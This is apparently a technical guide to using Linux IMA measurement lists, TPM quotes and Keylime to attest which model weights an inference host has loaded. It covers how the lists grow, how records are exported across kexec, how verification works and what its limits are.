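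Versioned directories often make the measurement list grow unnecessarily. A script that downloads the same model every night to a new directory, such as `/srv/models/chat-70b-2026-10-07/`, adds 35 records a night with the same 35 digests. The Hugging Face cache avoids this because IMA records the file behind the link, and that file's name changes only when its content does.

Containers can cause the same growth. IMA records the path inside the container, so two containers that mount the same volume at `/models` and `/opt/weights` produce two sets of records. If a security scanner on the host reads the image's layers directly, the paths contain the layers' long identifiers, which can change when someone rebuilds the image.

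Models may not be the main cause at all. Under the example policy, a log file that root reads once a minute, with new lines each time, adds 1,440 records a day. That is as many as 41 new models. Two commands help to find the largest sources:

```
LIST=/sys/kernel/security/integrity/ima/ascii_runtime_measurements
awk '{print $5}' $LIST | sort | uniq -c | sort -rn | head
awk '{print $4}' $LIST | sort | uniq -c | sort -rn | head
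```

The first prints the paths with the most records, which are usually logs and caches. The second prints the digests with the most records, which usually belong to files copied to several places.

The kernel build option `CONFIG_IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE` makes IMA add a record whenever it measures a file, even if the list already has an identical one. IMA still skips files with a valid cached result, so the list doesn't record every open.

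### Model A, model B, model A again

Suppose the example host loads `chat-70b`, switches to a second model, `code-70b`, and then switches back. Each model has 35 files, and nothing else on the host adds records.

| Step | Model in use | New records | Model records in the list | PCR 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `chat-70b` | 35 | 35 | Changes |
| 2 | `code-70b` | 35 | 70 | Changes |
| 3 | `chat-70b` | 0 | 70 | Stays the same |

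After step 3, the newest model records belong to `code-70b`, but the server is running `chat-70b`. A verifier who assumes the newest records describe the current model would identify the wrong one. Requesting a new quote doesn't help, because the register has the same value after steps 2 and 3. The measurement list shows which models the host has opened since boot, but not which one it is serving now.

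An operator whose kernel was built with `CONFIG_IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE` can make IMA record every model load by unmounting and remounting `/srv/models` before each switch. This clears the cached results, so IMA measures all 35 files again and adds 35 records. It is practical mainly with fs-verity digests, because ordinary file hashes would add 75 seconds to each switch. That kernel option is off by default, so most operators would have to build their own kernel.

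A small marker file can record each model switch on any kernel. Before starting the server, the launcher script writes a line such as `118 chat-70b` to a file on a measured filesystem and reads it back. The number goes up by one at each switch, so the content is always new and IMA adds one record. A verifier who knows the format can compute the expected digest for switch 118 and see that it came after switch 117. This is weaker evidence than a record of the weights, because anyone with root access could write the same line by hand.

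### Estimating the growth

A weight file's record takes 140 bytes in the binary list that the host has to store and send if the list uses the default template, and 149 bytes if it uses `ima-ngv2`. Each extra character in the file's path adds a byte.

The same record takes more space in kernel memory. According to *IMA templates* in the Linux kernel documentation, IMA allocates memory for each field separately and keeps a pointer and a length in the record. The kernel also keeps a template hash for each TPM bank and the links that connect the record to the list and the hash table. On a 64-bit kernel with two hash algorithms, these structures total about 450 bytes.

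For a host where every switch adds 35 new records, a month of 30 days gives:

records = 35 × switches per day × 30

| Pattern of use | Records after a month | Binary list | Kernel memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 models at fixed paths, any number of switches | 700 | 0.1 MB | 0.3 MB |
| New content or a new path at each switch, 10 a day | 10,500 | 1.5 MB | 4.7 MB |
| New content or a new path at each switch, 200 a day | 210,000 | 29 MB | 94 MB |

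The last row's 200 switches a day is plausible for a host that copies the weights to a fresh directory for every job, since each copy takes about 45 seconds over a 25 Gbit/s link.

The measurement list can grow much larger if its records include file signatures, which the `ima-sigv2` template adds. Linux 7.2 adds support for ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. An ML-DSA-65 signature takes 3,309 bytes, which brings each record to about 3.5 kB and the total in the last row of the table to about 730 MB. An operator who switches models often should leave these signatures out of the records unless the verifier needs them.

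To replace the estimate with a measurement, an administrator can read `runtime_measurements_count` in IMA's securityfs directory before and after a switch.

### Which limit comes first

Kernel memory is rarely the problem on a model server. The 94 MB in the busiest case is about 0.02 percent of 512 GB. Kernel memory could matter on a small virtual machine that runs for months.

Lookups in the hash table slow down as the list grows, because the table has a fixed size. It has 1,024 buckets, each with its own chain of records (Linux kernel stable tree, *kernel/linux.git/security/integrity, branch v7.2-rc3*, 2026). With 210,000 records, the average chain has 205, and IMA has to search the whole chain to confirm that a record is new. This should still take well under a millisecond, compared with 2.5 seconds to hash one weight file.

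The verifier normally reaches a limit first. A program can replay 210,000 records in less than a second, but the host has to send them. If a host sends the full 29 MB with every quote and the verifier requests a quote each minute, that host sends 42 GB a day. Sending only the records that the verifier hasn't checked yet solves this without changing the kernel.

Operators who restart hosts through kexec can hit a different limit much earlier, even with a short list, because the kernel reserves only a small amount of space for records added during the restart.

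### Carrying the list across kexec

The `CONFIG_IMA_KEXEC` option in the Linux kernel's */linux/security/integrity/ima/Kconfig* passes the measurement list to the next kernel, but is off by default. Without it, a full replay fails from the kexec restart until the next hard reboot.

With the option on, the running kernel reserves memory for the list when an administrator loads the new kernel, which may be hours before the new kernel boots. Records added in between have to fit in the spare space. By default, the kernel adds half a page, or 2 kB, and rounds the total up to a full page, which leaves 2 to 6 kB, enough for 14 to 43 records of 140 bytes. One new model adds 4.9 kB, so a single model swap during this period can overflow the buffer, and the new kernel then won't get the complete list.

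The simplest precaution is to stop the inference server first, then load the new kernel immediately before switching to it. An operator who builds the kernel can also raise `CONFIG_IMA_KEXEC_EXTRA_MEMORY_KB`. A value of 40 leaves room for about 290 more records.

A Linux kernel change helps a verifier notice an overflow. If the policy measures critical data, as the example policy does, IMA adds a `kexec_load` record when an administrator loads the new kernel and a `kexec_execute` record at the switch. Each record contains the size of the reserved memory, the size of the list and the number of records in the list. If `kexec_execute` is missing from the list on the new kernel, some earlier records are probably missing too.

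### Exporting records with staging

Linux 7.2 introduced staging, which lets user space save measurement records and then delete them from kernel memory. It requires a kernel built with `CONFIG_IMA_STAGING`, which is off by default. If the option is on, IMA's securityfs directory contains files whose names end in `_staged`. Only a process with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` can write to them.

The Linux kernel documentation's *IMA Measurements Export and Delete* describes two procedures. The first moves the whole list to a separate staging area, where a program can read it before confirming the deletion:

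```
I=/sys/kernel/security/integrity/ima
S=$I/binary_runtime_measurements_sha256_staged
D=/var/lib/ima-log
echo A > $S
cat $S > $D/part-000001 &&
  sync -f $D &&
  echo D > $S
```

`A` stages all records, and new ones go to an empty list. The kernel blocks new measurements only while it swaps two pointers, so the delay won't be noticeable on a server that is loading weights. `D` deletes the staged records, and the `&&` operators ensure that it runs only after the copy is safely on disk. If the script stops halfway, for example because the disk is full, the records stay in the staging area and the script can read them again.

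The second procedure deletes a given number of records from the beginning of the list, without a confirmation step:

```
L=$I/binary_runtime_measurements_sha256
cat $L > $D/current
echo 1050 > $L
```

The number has to come from replaying the saved list. Here the program should keep the first 1,050 records in `current` as part of its archive and discard the rest, which it will read again next time.

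Instructions from before June 2026 may use the wrong files. The final version accepts `A` and `D` only on a `_staged` file and a number only on an original file. In the Linux kernel patches from March, the number went to the `_staged` file, and in those from April, `A` went to the original file.

| Error | Command | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| "Invalid argument" | Any | The command went to the wrong file, or the host uses `ima_flush_htable` and the command was a number |
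| "File exists" | `A` | The staging area still contains records from an earlier export |
| "No such file or directory" | Any | There is nothing to stage or delete, or the list has fewer records than the number |
| "Permission denied" | `A` | A kexec restart has begun |
| "Stale file handle" | `D` or a number | A kexec restart has begun, and the next kernel will get these records |

Any number of programs can read the list files at once, but a program that opens one for writing locks out all others until it closes the file. An agent that tries to read the list during an export may therefore get an error and should try again.

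The lock doesn't last from one command to the next in these scripts, because each `echo` opens and closes the file. This is most dangerous with the second procedure. Suppose two agents both read a list of 3,000 records and both decide to delete the first 1,050. After the first agent deletes them, the second deletes records 1,051 to 2,100 of the original list, which neither agent had archived. With a list of 2,000, the second deletion would fail because only 950 records would be left. Only one service on a host should export records, and other programs should get them from that service.

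### Records that arrive after the quote

An agent should take the quote before it exports the list, so that the list contains everything the quote covers. The next check covers the few records added between the two steps.

Suppose the quote covers 1,050 records and the list has 1,052 when the agent exports it. With the first procedure, the agent saves all 1,052 and has the kernel delete them. The agent then replays the saved records until the result matches the quote, sends the verifier the first 1,050 and keeps the other two. If the kernel adds 40 records before the next quote, the agent puts the two it kept in front of those 40. With the second procedure, the agent has the kernel delete only the first 1,050 records, so the other two stay in the kernel until the next export.

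For the next check, the verifier has to start the replay from the PCR value it reached after record 1,050. In the toy example from the beginning, template hashes of 12, 45 and 30 took the register from 0 to 12, then 28, then 24. If an agent deletes the first two records, a verifier who replays the third from zero gets 30 instead of 24. Replaying it from the stored value of 28 gives the correct result.

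A new verifier has no stored value and needs the whole list, so the agent can't decide by itself which records to send. The Linux kernel documentation leaves that decision to the verifier.

### What deletion leaves in memory

By default, deleting a record frees only its file digest and path, because the kernel keeps the template hash to recognise duplicates. Deleting a weight file's record therefore frees about 130 of its 450 bytes. On the busiest host in the earlier table, a month of exports would reduce IMA's memory use from 94 MB to 67 MB, a modest saving for the effort. If the records contain ML-DSA signatures, deletion frees more than 90 percent of each one, because the signature is by far the largest part.

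The boot parameter `ima_flush_htable` makes the kernel delete the records completely. At each deletion, the kernel also replaces the hash table with an empty one, so IMA can record a file again even if it already recorded that file before the last export. The Linux kernel patch describes this as accepting duplicate records in exchange for lower memory use.

Those duplicates can be useful on a host that switches models. Suppose the service exports and deletes the records after each switch, and the operator remounts the model volume before the next switch. When the host returns to `chat-70b` in step 3 of the earlier example, IMA measures its files again, finds no match in the empty table and adds 35 records. The archive then shows the models in the order A, B, A, even with the kernel's normal duplicate check. The replay still works because the kernel extends the register for each duplicate.

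The parameter works only with the first procedure. To delete a chosen number of records from the hash table, the kernel would have to remove them one at a time and delay new measurements meanwhile. The parameter also has no effect on a kernel built with `CONFIG_IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE`, which frees deleted records completely anyway.

### Staging during a kexec restart

If a kexec restart begins after an export program has staged records but before it has deleted them, the kernel passes the staged records to the next kernel ahead of the current ones, which keeps them in order. Once IMA stops measuring during the restart, the kernel refuses to stage or delete records. An export program that gets "Stale file handle" then should discard its latest copy, because the same records will appear in the next kernel's list.

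The agent still needs its archive after the restart because the archive holds the only copy of the records it deleted earlier. The next kernel doesn't receive the template hashes of deleted records, according to an earlier Linux kernel patch, so it may add new records for files that the list covered before the restart.

With staging, the record count in `kexec_load` and `kexec_execute` includes deleted records. A verifier can compare this count with the number of records in the archive to see whether the agent has lost any. The count starts again after each kexec restart.

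### Why the kernel has two procedures

Roberto Sassu of Huawei proposed staging the whole measurement list, while Steven Chen and Gregory Lumen of Microsoft wanted a single command that trims the list to a chosen point.

In a December 2025 message to a Linux kernel mailing list, Lumen argued that staging was more complex than necessary because a user-space program could do the same with trimming and a lock. He also found that the first version would lose the staged records if a kexec restart came between staging and copying. Sassu fixed this as Lumen had suggested, by passing the records to the next kernel, but the fix made the change larger.

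In the thread *IMA event log trimming*, one developer objected that programs collecting the list would have to look in several places, and that distributions would have to agree on where to put the exported parts and how to name them. With trimming, the programs could keep reading the list from the same place as before.

Mimi Zohar, who maintains IMA, pointed out that both designs break existing verifiers, which go through the list from the beginning and can't match it to the PCRs after any deletion. This is why the feature has its own build option. At the time, she also saw no clear benefit in staging over trimming.

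By May 2026 Zohar had come to prefer staging. Chen argued in the Linux kernel discussion that deleting N records needed about half as much kernel code and held the lock for the shortest possible time. In the use his colleague Lakshmi Ramasubramanian described, an agent locks the list, sends the quote and the records to the remote service, waits until the service has checked them, and only then deletes the records it sent. Zohar replied that the only reason to remove records was to free memory, and that deleting an exact number seemed necessary only if nobody was saving them. She called deleting N records a concession to Microsoft's environment and "definitely not the recommended solution". Sassu was willing to support it but said it didn't fit his use, and asked to keep both methods.

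Both went into Linux 7.2. According to Zohar (2026), in *integrity*, the developers had rejected other approaches because of filesystem constraints, locking, and the need for a new type of record.

Zohar's objection is less convincing for an agent that archives what it deletes, because waiting for the verifier's approval is a sensible precaution. But Ramasubramanian's sequence locks every other reader out of the list while the agent waits for a remote service. The first procedure is better for the example host because it can't delete records that the agent hasn't seen, it works with `ima_flush_htable`, and a failed copy does no damage.

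### Keeping the exported records

The archive doesn't need special protection against changes, because the replay reveals any edit. The danger is losing it.

If the exported records are lost, a verifier starting from zero can't check anything on that host until the next hard reboot, including the records the kernel still has, because the replay can't reach them. A verifier with a stored PCR value can continue only if the agent lost nothing after that point. In *Implement IMA Event Log Trimming*, Lumen described this as the alternative to keeping the full log, with the trim position and the starting PCR values in secure storage. Starting from a stored value is enough for one verifier who checks regularly, but not for an auditor who arrives later. Sassu (2026), in *doc*, therefore advises agents to keep all the records they obtain, even if their current verifier needs only the newest.

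Losing the records can also hide a model until the host reboots. By default, the kernel keeps the template hashes of deleted records, so it treats `chat-70b` as already recorded and adds no new record, even if the server restarts or the volume is remounted. If the archive held the only copy of the record, the only remaining evidence of that model is in the register.

Such a loss looks much like tampering from outside, since the replay fails in both cases. A message in *IMA event log trimming* proposed that the kernel publish the number of deleted records so operators could tell the two apart. The merged version has no file for this count, which appears only in the kexec records. If the first line of the list isn't `boot_aggregate`, someone has deleted records.

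A few habits make the archive reliable:

- Write each export to a new numbered file and never change it afterwards. Appending to one large file would make IMA hash the whole file again whenever root reads it.
- Send a copy to another machine before deleting the records from the kernel. Even in the busiest case, this comes to about 1 MB a day.
- Group the files by the TPM's reset counter, which is part of every quote. It changes at a hard reboot, when a new chain begins, but not at a kexec restart. Linux's own boot identifier changes at both.

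Under the example policy, an agent running as root adds one record to the measurement list each time it reads a new export file. These records are harmless, but they keep the list from ever being quite empty.

### Options on older kernels

Kernels before 7.2 can't delete records, so the operator has to slow the growth or restart the list.

Stable paths help most and involve no trade-off. Each model should have one directory whose name contains no date or job number, and every container should mount it at the same path. An update should replace only the files that have changed. If a fine-tuned version changes all 30 weight files but not the five tokenizer and configuration files, the next load adds 30 records instead of 35. An operator who has to keep several versions can give each a fixed directory and switch between them with a symbolic link. IMA records the path behind the link, so returning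 to an old version adds no records.

Narrower rules produce fewer records but also less evidence. It is better to exclude, by label or owner, the few noisy files that the earlier commands find than to drop the rules for root's reads.

Fewer, larger files reduce the number of records per model. If the 140 GB were in five files instead of 30, each new model would add about 10 records. This suits hosts that use fs-verity, because with ordinary file hashes, larger files make parallel hashing less effective.

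A planned hard reboot clears both the list and the register. In the busiest case, rebooting once a week keeps the list below 49,000 records from models, or about 7 MB. Many operators already reboot that often to install kernel updates, but a kexec restart doesn't clear both the list and the register. Before the reboot, the agent should save the full list together with a last quote. Without that quote, the saved list can't be verified, because the reboot clears the register value that confirmed it.

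Running each model in its own virtual machine, with its own virtual TPM, starts a new measurement list at every switch. The list contains only the files that the machine has opened for that model, which also removes the A, B, A problem. However, switching takes longer because the new machine has to boot and hash all its programs and libraries before it can load the weights.

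## Checking the list against the expected model

The verifier receives a quote, a set of register values and a measurement list from the host. It has to check them in a fixed order, because a correct digest for a weight file is evidence only if the list matches the quote.

1. Check the quote's signature and nonce.
2. Replay the list until the result equals the quoted PCR 10.
3. Check the `boot_aggregate` record against the startup registers.
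4. Confirm which policy was in force.
5. Compare the file records with reference values.

### From the quote to a list the verifier can use

After receiving the verifier's nonce, the host takes the quote and then copies the list:

```
tpm2_quote -c ak.ctx -l sha256:0,1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10 -q "$NONCE" \
  -m quote.msg -s quote.sig -o quote.pcrs
cat /sys/kernel/security/integrity/ima/binary_runtime_measurements > list.bin
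```

The verifier then runs:

```
tpm2_checkquote -u ak.pub -m quote.msg -s quote.sig -f quote.pcrs \
  -g sha256 -q "$NONCE"
```

The key in `ak.pub` must be the one whose certificate the verifier checked earlier, not a copy that arrives with the quote. The TPM signs a hash of the selected registers, so the command also checks that the values in `quote.pcrs` produce that hash, and prints them. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) tried the command on a software TPM. The command accepted a fresh quote and rejected the same quote when he presented it again under a new nonce.

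This program replays the list. It assumes a little-endian host, a current kernel and records that all belong to PCR 10:

```python
import hashlib, struct, sys

data = open(sys.argv[1], "rb").read()
quoted = bytes.fromhex(sys.argv[2])
pcr, pos, rows = bytes(32), 0, []

def take(n):
    global pos
    pos += n
    return data[pos - n:pos]

def take_field():
    return take(struct.unpack("<I", take(4))[0])

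while pos < len(data) and pcr != quoted:
    take(4)                              # PCR index
    violation = take(20) == bytes(20)    # template hash
    take_field()                         # template name
    fields = take_field()                # digest, path and any signature
    value = b"\xff" * 32 if violation else hashlib.sha256(fields).digest()
    pcr = hashlib.sha256(pcr + value).digest()
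    n = struct.unpack_from("<I", fields)[0]
    kind, _, digest = fields[4:4 + n].partition(b"\0")
    path = fields[8 + n:].split(b"\0")[0].decode()
    rows.append(("violation" if violation else kind.decode() + digest.hex())
                + " " + path)

if pcr != quoted:
    sys.exit("The list does not match the quote")
print(*rows, sep="\n")
```

The program stops at the record where the replay reaches the quoted value, so it leaves out any records added after the quote. For a list from a file whose name ends in `_sha256`, the program needs 32 wherever it has 20. Later checks should use only the lines this program prints, because the text version of the list is a separate file that an operator could edit while sending an unaltered binary version.

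The first record should contain this value, computed from the quoted registers:

boot_aggregate = H(PCR0 || PCR1 || … || PCR9)

Even if the aggregate matches, the verifier has to compare registers 0 to 9 with reference values for the firmware, boot loader and kernel, because a modified kernel would also produce a consistent aggregate.

The verifier next reads the IMA policy from the `ima_policy_loaded` records or, on an older kernel, looks for the digest of the policy file. The policy records or digest should appear in the list before the model's records.

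### When the first record has a different name

Kernels built with `IMA_INIT_LATE_SYNC`, which starts IMA later so that a slow TPM driver is ready, use a different name for the first record. In McDowell's patch, the name is `boot_aggregate_late`. Verifiers that look only for `boot_aggregate` will reject these hosts or fail to find the record. The build option determines the name, so these kernels use it at every boot, even if the TPM was ready in time.

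If IMA starts late, the list can omit files read early in startup. Zohar (2026), in *[PATCH] ima*, reported a test that added a record at both the earlier and later starting points. On IBM Z and PowerVM systems, there were about 30 records between the two. Yun, in *[PATCH v6 0/4] introduce IMA_INIT_LATE_SYNC option*, explains that built-in drivers can cause such gaps when they call helper programs that read files from the initramfs, the small filesystem Linux uses during startup. On a kernel with the IMA_INIT_LATE_SYNC option, drivers that do this should be loadable modules.

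The gap doesn't affect the weights, because the inference server starts much later. The verifier does lack direct evidence about some early programs. Many boot loaders measure the whole initramfs into PCR 9, and on those hosts a reference value for that register covers the content of the files missing from the list.

### Building the reference values

The best source for the model files is a manifest from the publisher, meaning a list of file names and SHA-256 values with a signature. The verifier should get the publisher's public key separately from the download, and do the work on a machine that the host's operator doesn't control:

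```
gpg --verify SHA256SUMS.asc SHA256SUMS
sha256sum -c SHA256SUMS
sha256sum *.safetensors *.json *.jinja |
  sed 's|^|sha256:|; s|  | /srv/models/chat-70b/|' > reference.txt
```

The last command writes each value in the format that the replay program prints. The manifest has to include the tokenizer and chat template as well as the weights. Some publishers list checksums only for large files, and many sign nothing. In those cases, the verifier can download a fixed revision of the model and compute the values itself, but this shows only that the host has the same files as the download site. If someone replaced the files on the site, both copies would be wrong.

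For fs-verity records, `fsverity digest` replaces the last command, with the same settings as on the host:

```
fsverity digest --hash-alg=sha256 --block-size=4096 \
  *.safetensors *.json *.jinja |
  sed 's|^|verity:|; s| | /srv/models/chat-70b/|' > reference.txt
```

Programs, libraries and Python files need reference values too. If every host uses one system image, the verifier can mount that image and hash its contents:

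```
cd /mnt/image
find . -xdev -type f -exec sha256sum {} + |
  sed 's|^|sha256:|; s|  \./| /|' >> reference.txt
```

Copying the measurement list of a running host is quicker, but it approves whatever that host contained at the time, including a backdoored server.

If every model record differs from its expected value, the likely cause is a format error, such as a different fs-verity block size, SHA-512 digests from the host, or a missing `verity:` prefix.

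### Why the order of loading doesn't matter

A server with eight workers may open the 30 weight files in a different order at each start, which changes the final value of PCR 10. The list keeps the records in the order the files were opened, so replaying it still produces the quoted value. The verifier can then sort the records and look up each one separately.

In the toy example from the beginning, swapping the last two records changed the final value from 24 to 35. A verifier who expects exactly 24 would reject a clean host that used the second order. With the list, the verifier can instead replay the records, get the quoted 35, and see that they are the same three records.

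Comparing a register with a fixed value works when the order of measurements never changes. Sokolov put a stand-in digest for a model into PCR 3 during a simulated startup, without hashing an actual model file, and compared the quoted registers with a saved good state. The comparison detected a different digest in PCR 3 even though the signature was still valid. On the example host, registers 0 to 9 can be compared with fixed values, but PCR 10 has to be checked by replaying the measurement list.

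### Four results from one check

These commands compare the replayed list with the reference values. `$PCR10` is the quoted value without its `0x` prefix.

```
export LC_ALL=C
python3 replay.py list.bin "$PCR10" | sort -u > seen.txt
sort -u reference.txt > expected.txt
grep -F ' /srv/models/chat-70b/' seen.txt | comm -23 - expected.txt
grep -F ' /srv/models/chat-70b/' expected.txt | comm -13 seen.txt -
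grep '^violation' seen.txt
```

The first comparison prints model records that match no reference value. The second prints reference values that have no matching record. The last command prints violations anywhere on the host.

#### All records match

Nothing appears, so the kernel has measured all 35 model files since startup, each with the expected content. The verifier should then run the first comparison on the whole list, because an adapter in another directory would not show up under `/srv/models/chat-70b/`. If nothing appears there either, the verifier can accept the host and save the PCR value and record count for the next check. A host that switches models may have matching records for several of them, and the list doesn't show which one is in use.

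#### The tokenizer record differs

`tokenizer.json` appears in both comparisons, with its actual digest in the first and the expected one in the second. A program read a version of the file that differs from the expected one. The publisher may have released a correction, or a conversion tool may have saved the same data with different spacing. Someone may also have swapped token IDs to change the model's answers.

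The verifier can't distinguish these cases from the digest alone, so it needs the file itself. It should first hash the copy it receives and compare the result with the record, because an operator could send a harmless version instead. Then `jq -S .` puts both files into the same layout, and `diff` shows any real changes. Until someone has explained the difference, users shouldn't rely on the host's replies.

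If the change was harmless, the verifier adds the new digest to its reference values. Otherwise the operator restores the file, reboots and loads the model again. Without the reboot, the wrong record stays in the list next to the correct one, and the verifier can't tell which version the server is using.

#### One weight file has no record

Weight file 7 appears only in the second comparison. Nobody can have deleted its record from a list that replays correctly, so the kernel never added a record with the expected digest and path before the quote. That leaves several explanations:

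| Cause | Serious? | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The server hadn't opened the file when the host took the quote | No | Send the server a request and ask for a new quote |
| The record has another path, such as a container path or a temporary download name | Usually not | Search the whole list for the expected digest |
| The server opened the file before the policy took effect | Not in itself, but there is no evidence for the file | Restart the server |
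| Several hosts share the model, and this one doesn't need the file | No | Check the lists of the other hosts |
| The server got this part of the weights over the network or from an unmeasured filesystem | Yes | Check the loader options and the policy |
| Someone loaded a policy with an exception for the file | Yes | Compare the policy with its reference value |
| An attacker controls the kernel | Yes | The list can't show this; reinstall the host from a trusted image |

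Harmless causes of a missing file are more common than serious ones, but the list looks the same either way. The verifier should search for the file's digest first, because that takes seconds and needs no cooperation from the operator. If the search finds nothing, the operator reboots, starts the server before any other program reads the model, and sends a new quote. If the file is still missing, the verifier has to treat it as unmeasured.

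Running `sha256sum` on the file would stop the alarm, but the new record would hide the only sign that the server had loaded its weights from somewhere else.

#### A violation appears

After a violation on a weight file, a record with the correct digest is no longer enough to confirm that the expected weights were loaded. The operator should find the program that wrote to the file, mount the volume read-only, reboot and load the model again.

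The path in a violation record is less reliable than the paths in other records. The kernel extends the register with the same value for every violation, so the replay succeeds whatever path the record contains. An operator could change `/srv/models/chat-70b/model-00007-of-00030.safetensors` to `/var/log/audit/audit.log` in the list, and the quote would still match. A verifier who doesn't trust the operator therefore can't dismiss a violation just because the recorded path is a log file. Excluding logs by label in the IMA policy is a practical solution, because a healthy host then has no violations.

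A record with a zero digest, from a direct read or a file without fs-verity, shows up as a differing record. The operator has to fix the cause and load the model again.

### How Keylime does these checks

Keylime is an open-source system that automates most of this procedure. Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) describe its four parts in *PRA-TLS*. An agent on the monitored host collects the list and the quotes, a registrar checks that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM, and a verifier evaluates the evidence. Administrators control the system with a command-line tool called the tenant. According to Keylime's *Attestation Security*, each of the verifier's periodic checks can cover the firmware's startup log as well as IMA's records.

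The verifier's reference values are in a runtime policy, a JSON file that is separate from the host's IMA policy. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* sets out its format. The main part assigns each path a list of permitted digests, and `excludes` contains patterns for paths that the verifier should ignore:

```
"digests": {
  "/srv/models/chat-70b/tokenizer.json": ["4be1…70c2"],
  "/srv/models/chat-70b/model-00007-of-00030.safetensors": ["9f3b…e21d"]
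},
"excludes": ["/var/log/.*"]
```

The Keylime tool `keylime-policy` can build this file from a plain list of checksums and sign it:

```
sha256sum *.safetensors *.json *.jinja |
  sed 's|  |  /srv/models/chat-70b/|' > allowlist.txt
keylime-policy create runtime --allowlist allowlist.txt --output policy.json
keylime-policy sign runtime -r policy.json -k signing-key.pem -o signed.json
```

The list also needs the lines for the system image. An older script in the documentation, `create_runtime_policy.sh`, uses SHA-1 unless the administrator chooses another algorithm with `-a`, so its default output won't match SHA-256 records.

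Exclusions have to be narrow. Excluding a pattern such as `/srv/.*` to stop an alarm about a new model directory would also stop every later alarm about changed weights under `/srv`.

Keylime's verifier stores the number of records it has checked and the PCR value it had reached, and requests only later records from the agent. When it finds a file that isn't on the allowlist, it writes a message such as "File not found in allowlist", marks the host as failed and stops polling it. Keylime can also revoke the host's network keys. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues tested this by running a script that wasn't on the list. Keylime detected it in under a second, and the other servers had cut their encrypted connections to the host about three seconds after the script started.

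The sample IMA policy in Keylime's documentation has two gaps for a model host. It has no FILE_CHECK rule, so it measures only programs, executable mappings and driver modules, and it excludes tmpfs and overlayfs completely. If an administrator copies this policy, the host passes every check even though IMA has no record of the weights.

The second gap is that the runtime policy's format can specify which digests are permitted but not which files must appear. Keylime therefore detects a changed tokenizer but not a missing weight file, even under the policy for the example host. The operator needs a separate completeness check, such as the second comparison above. Keylime also checks each record separately, so if the policy permits two versions of a model, a host with the new weights and the old tokenizer passes.

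File signatures can replace the list of digests, but according to the documentation, they don't protect against files being renamed or replaced with older versions. If a publisher signs a 70-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one with the same key, an operator could put the small model's files under the large model's path, and every signature would still be valid. Digests are safer for weights, which change only when the operator decides to change them.

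Verifier software can also have flaws. Vulners' *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks* describes one that an attacker with root access on a monitored machine could exploit. Because the nonce never changes, an old quote can pass as a new one. Operators should check that their version of Keylime has the fix.

### Newer record formats and exported lists

Keylime's documentation uses the templates `ima-ng`, `ima-sig` and `ima-buf`, but mentions neither `ima-ngv2` nor exported records, so Keylime may not support either. Ueno (2022) ported Keylime's record parser to Rust a few weeks before the release of Linux 5.19, the first kernel with `ima-ngv2`. The parser handles each template separately, so any support for `ima-ngv2` must have been added later.

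An administrator can test whether Keylime accepts `ima-ngv2` records in a few minutes by enabling fs-verity on a small file on a test host, measuring it with `template=ima-ngv2`, adding the digest to the runtime policy and watching the verifier's log. If Keylime rejects the record, the IMA rule can use `ima-ng` instead, which records the fs-verity digest in the ordinary format. The verifier must then track which reference values are fs-verity digests, because the records no longer show this.

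Exported lists are a harder problem because the verifier reads the list in instalments. Suppose the verifier has checked 1,050 records, the host exports and deletes them, and the kernel adds 40 more. A request that starts at record 1,051 returns no records because the kernel's list now has only 40, but PCR 10 has changed, so the replay fails. To prevent this, the agent would have to count the deleted records and read the archive when necessary. Until a test shows that it does, a host under Keylime should keep its full list in the kernel.

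### False alarms after system updates

In 2025, Ruffin and colleagues presented a case study of Keylime at DSN, a conference on dependable computer systems. According to a summary by Sasaki and colleagues, Ruffin's team tested continuous checks based on Keylime and IMA, and found that unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail them. The team also identified five weaknesses that let an attacker's changes go undetected.

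The false alarms come from how Keylime uses its runtime policy. If an automatic update replaces the C library on the example host, the next program to start loads a library with a digest that isn't in the policy. Keylime then marks the host as failed and stops polling it, so a harmless update also ends the monitoring. Staff who see this every week will learn to approve new digests without checking them.

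Ruffin and colleagues generated the policies dynamically so that the reference values would match the system as it changed. For the example host, this means holding updates in a local package repository, hashing the new files there, and sending the new runtime policy to the verifier before any host installs the updates. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) instead proposes delivering signatures with the updates, so that the monitoring system can verify the changed files. This reduces the work of maintaining the lists, but an old library with a known security hole still has a valid signature.

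Sasaki and colleagues object that even with dynamic policies, the method depends on continuous online monitoring. This is less of a problem for a model server, which has to be online anyway to answer requests. An operator can also avoid most of the trouble by turning off automatic updates, replacing the whole system image on a schedule, and computing reference values from each new image.

### Letting the server compute the digest

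In all the checks so far, the kernel computes the digest of the weights. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, October 2026), a workshop paper, outlines a different arrangement for a secret model behind an open-source inference server, in which the server hashes the weights it loads. The server runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the machine's launch measurement and IMA's list identify the server's code. The server puts the digest into the signed evidence, in a data field of the processor's report, a runtime register or the IMA list.

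The verifier accepts the digest because it has read the server's source code and knows that this code is running. That makes the server part of what the verifier has to trust:

| | The kernel computes the digest | The server computes the digest |
|---|---|---|
| Software the verifier must trust | The kernel and the IMA policy | The kernel, the IMA policy, the server and every library or setting that can change how it hashes |
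| Weights streamed over the network | No record | The server can hash them |
| Changes in storage after the hash | Possible, unless the host uses fs-verity or dm-verity | No effect, if the server hashes the same bytes in memory that it then uses |
| Changes to the server software | None | The developers have to add the hashing and keep it correct |

Both arrangements still require trust in the hardware, and both need IMA or something similar to identify the server. The server's digest is better evidence if the hashing code is short and reads the same buffer that the GPU receives. That is hard to confirm for a Python server with plugins, custom loaders and dozens of options. The kernel's digest is easier to check for the example host, which has published weights in local files, but a host that has to stream its weights needs the server's digest.

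Imamura is mainly concerned with where the reference value comes from. If the weights are secret, the verifier can't compute their digest and has to accept the one the vendor supplies. A match then shows only that the server loaded the file the vendor intended. Imamura proposes running an audit program, such as a test of resistance to prompt injection, on the weights inside a separate protected machine. That machine's processor signs the weights' digest together with the test settings and the score. The verifier compares the signed digest with the one from the inference server. If the two match, the verifier learns how the loaded model scored without seeing the weights.

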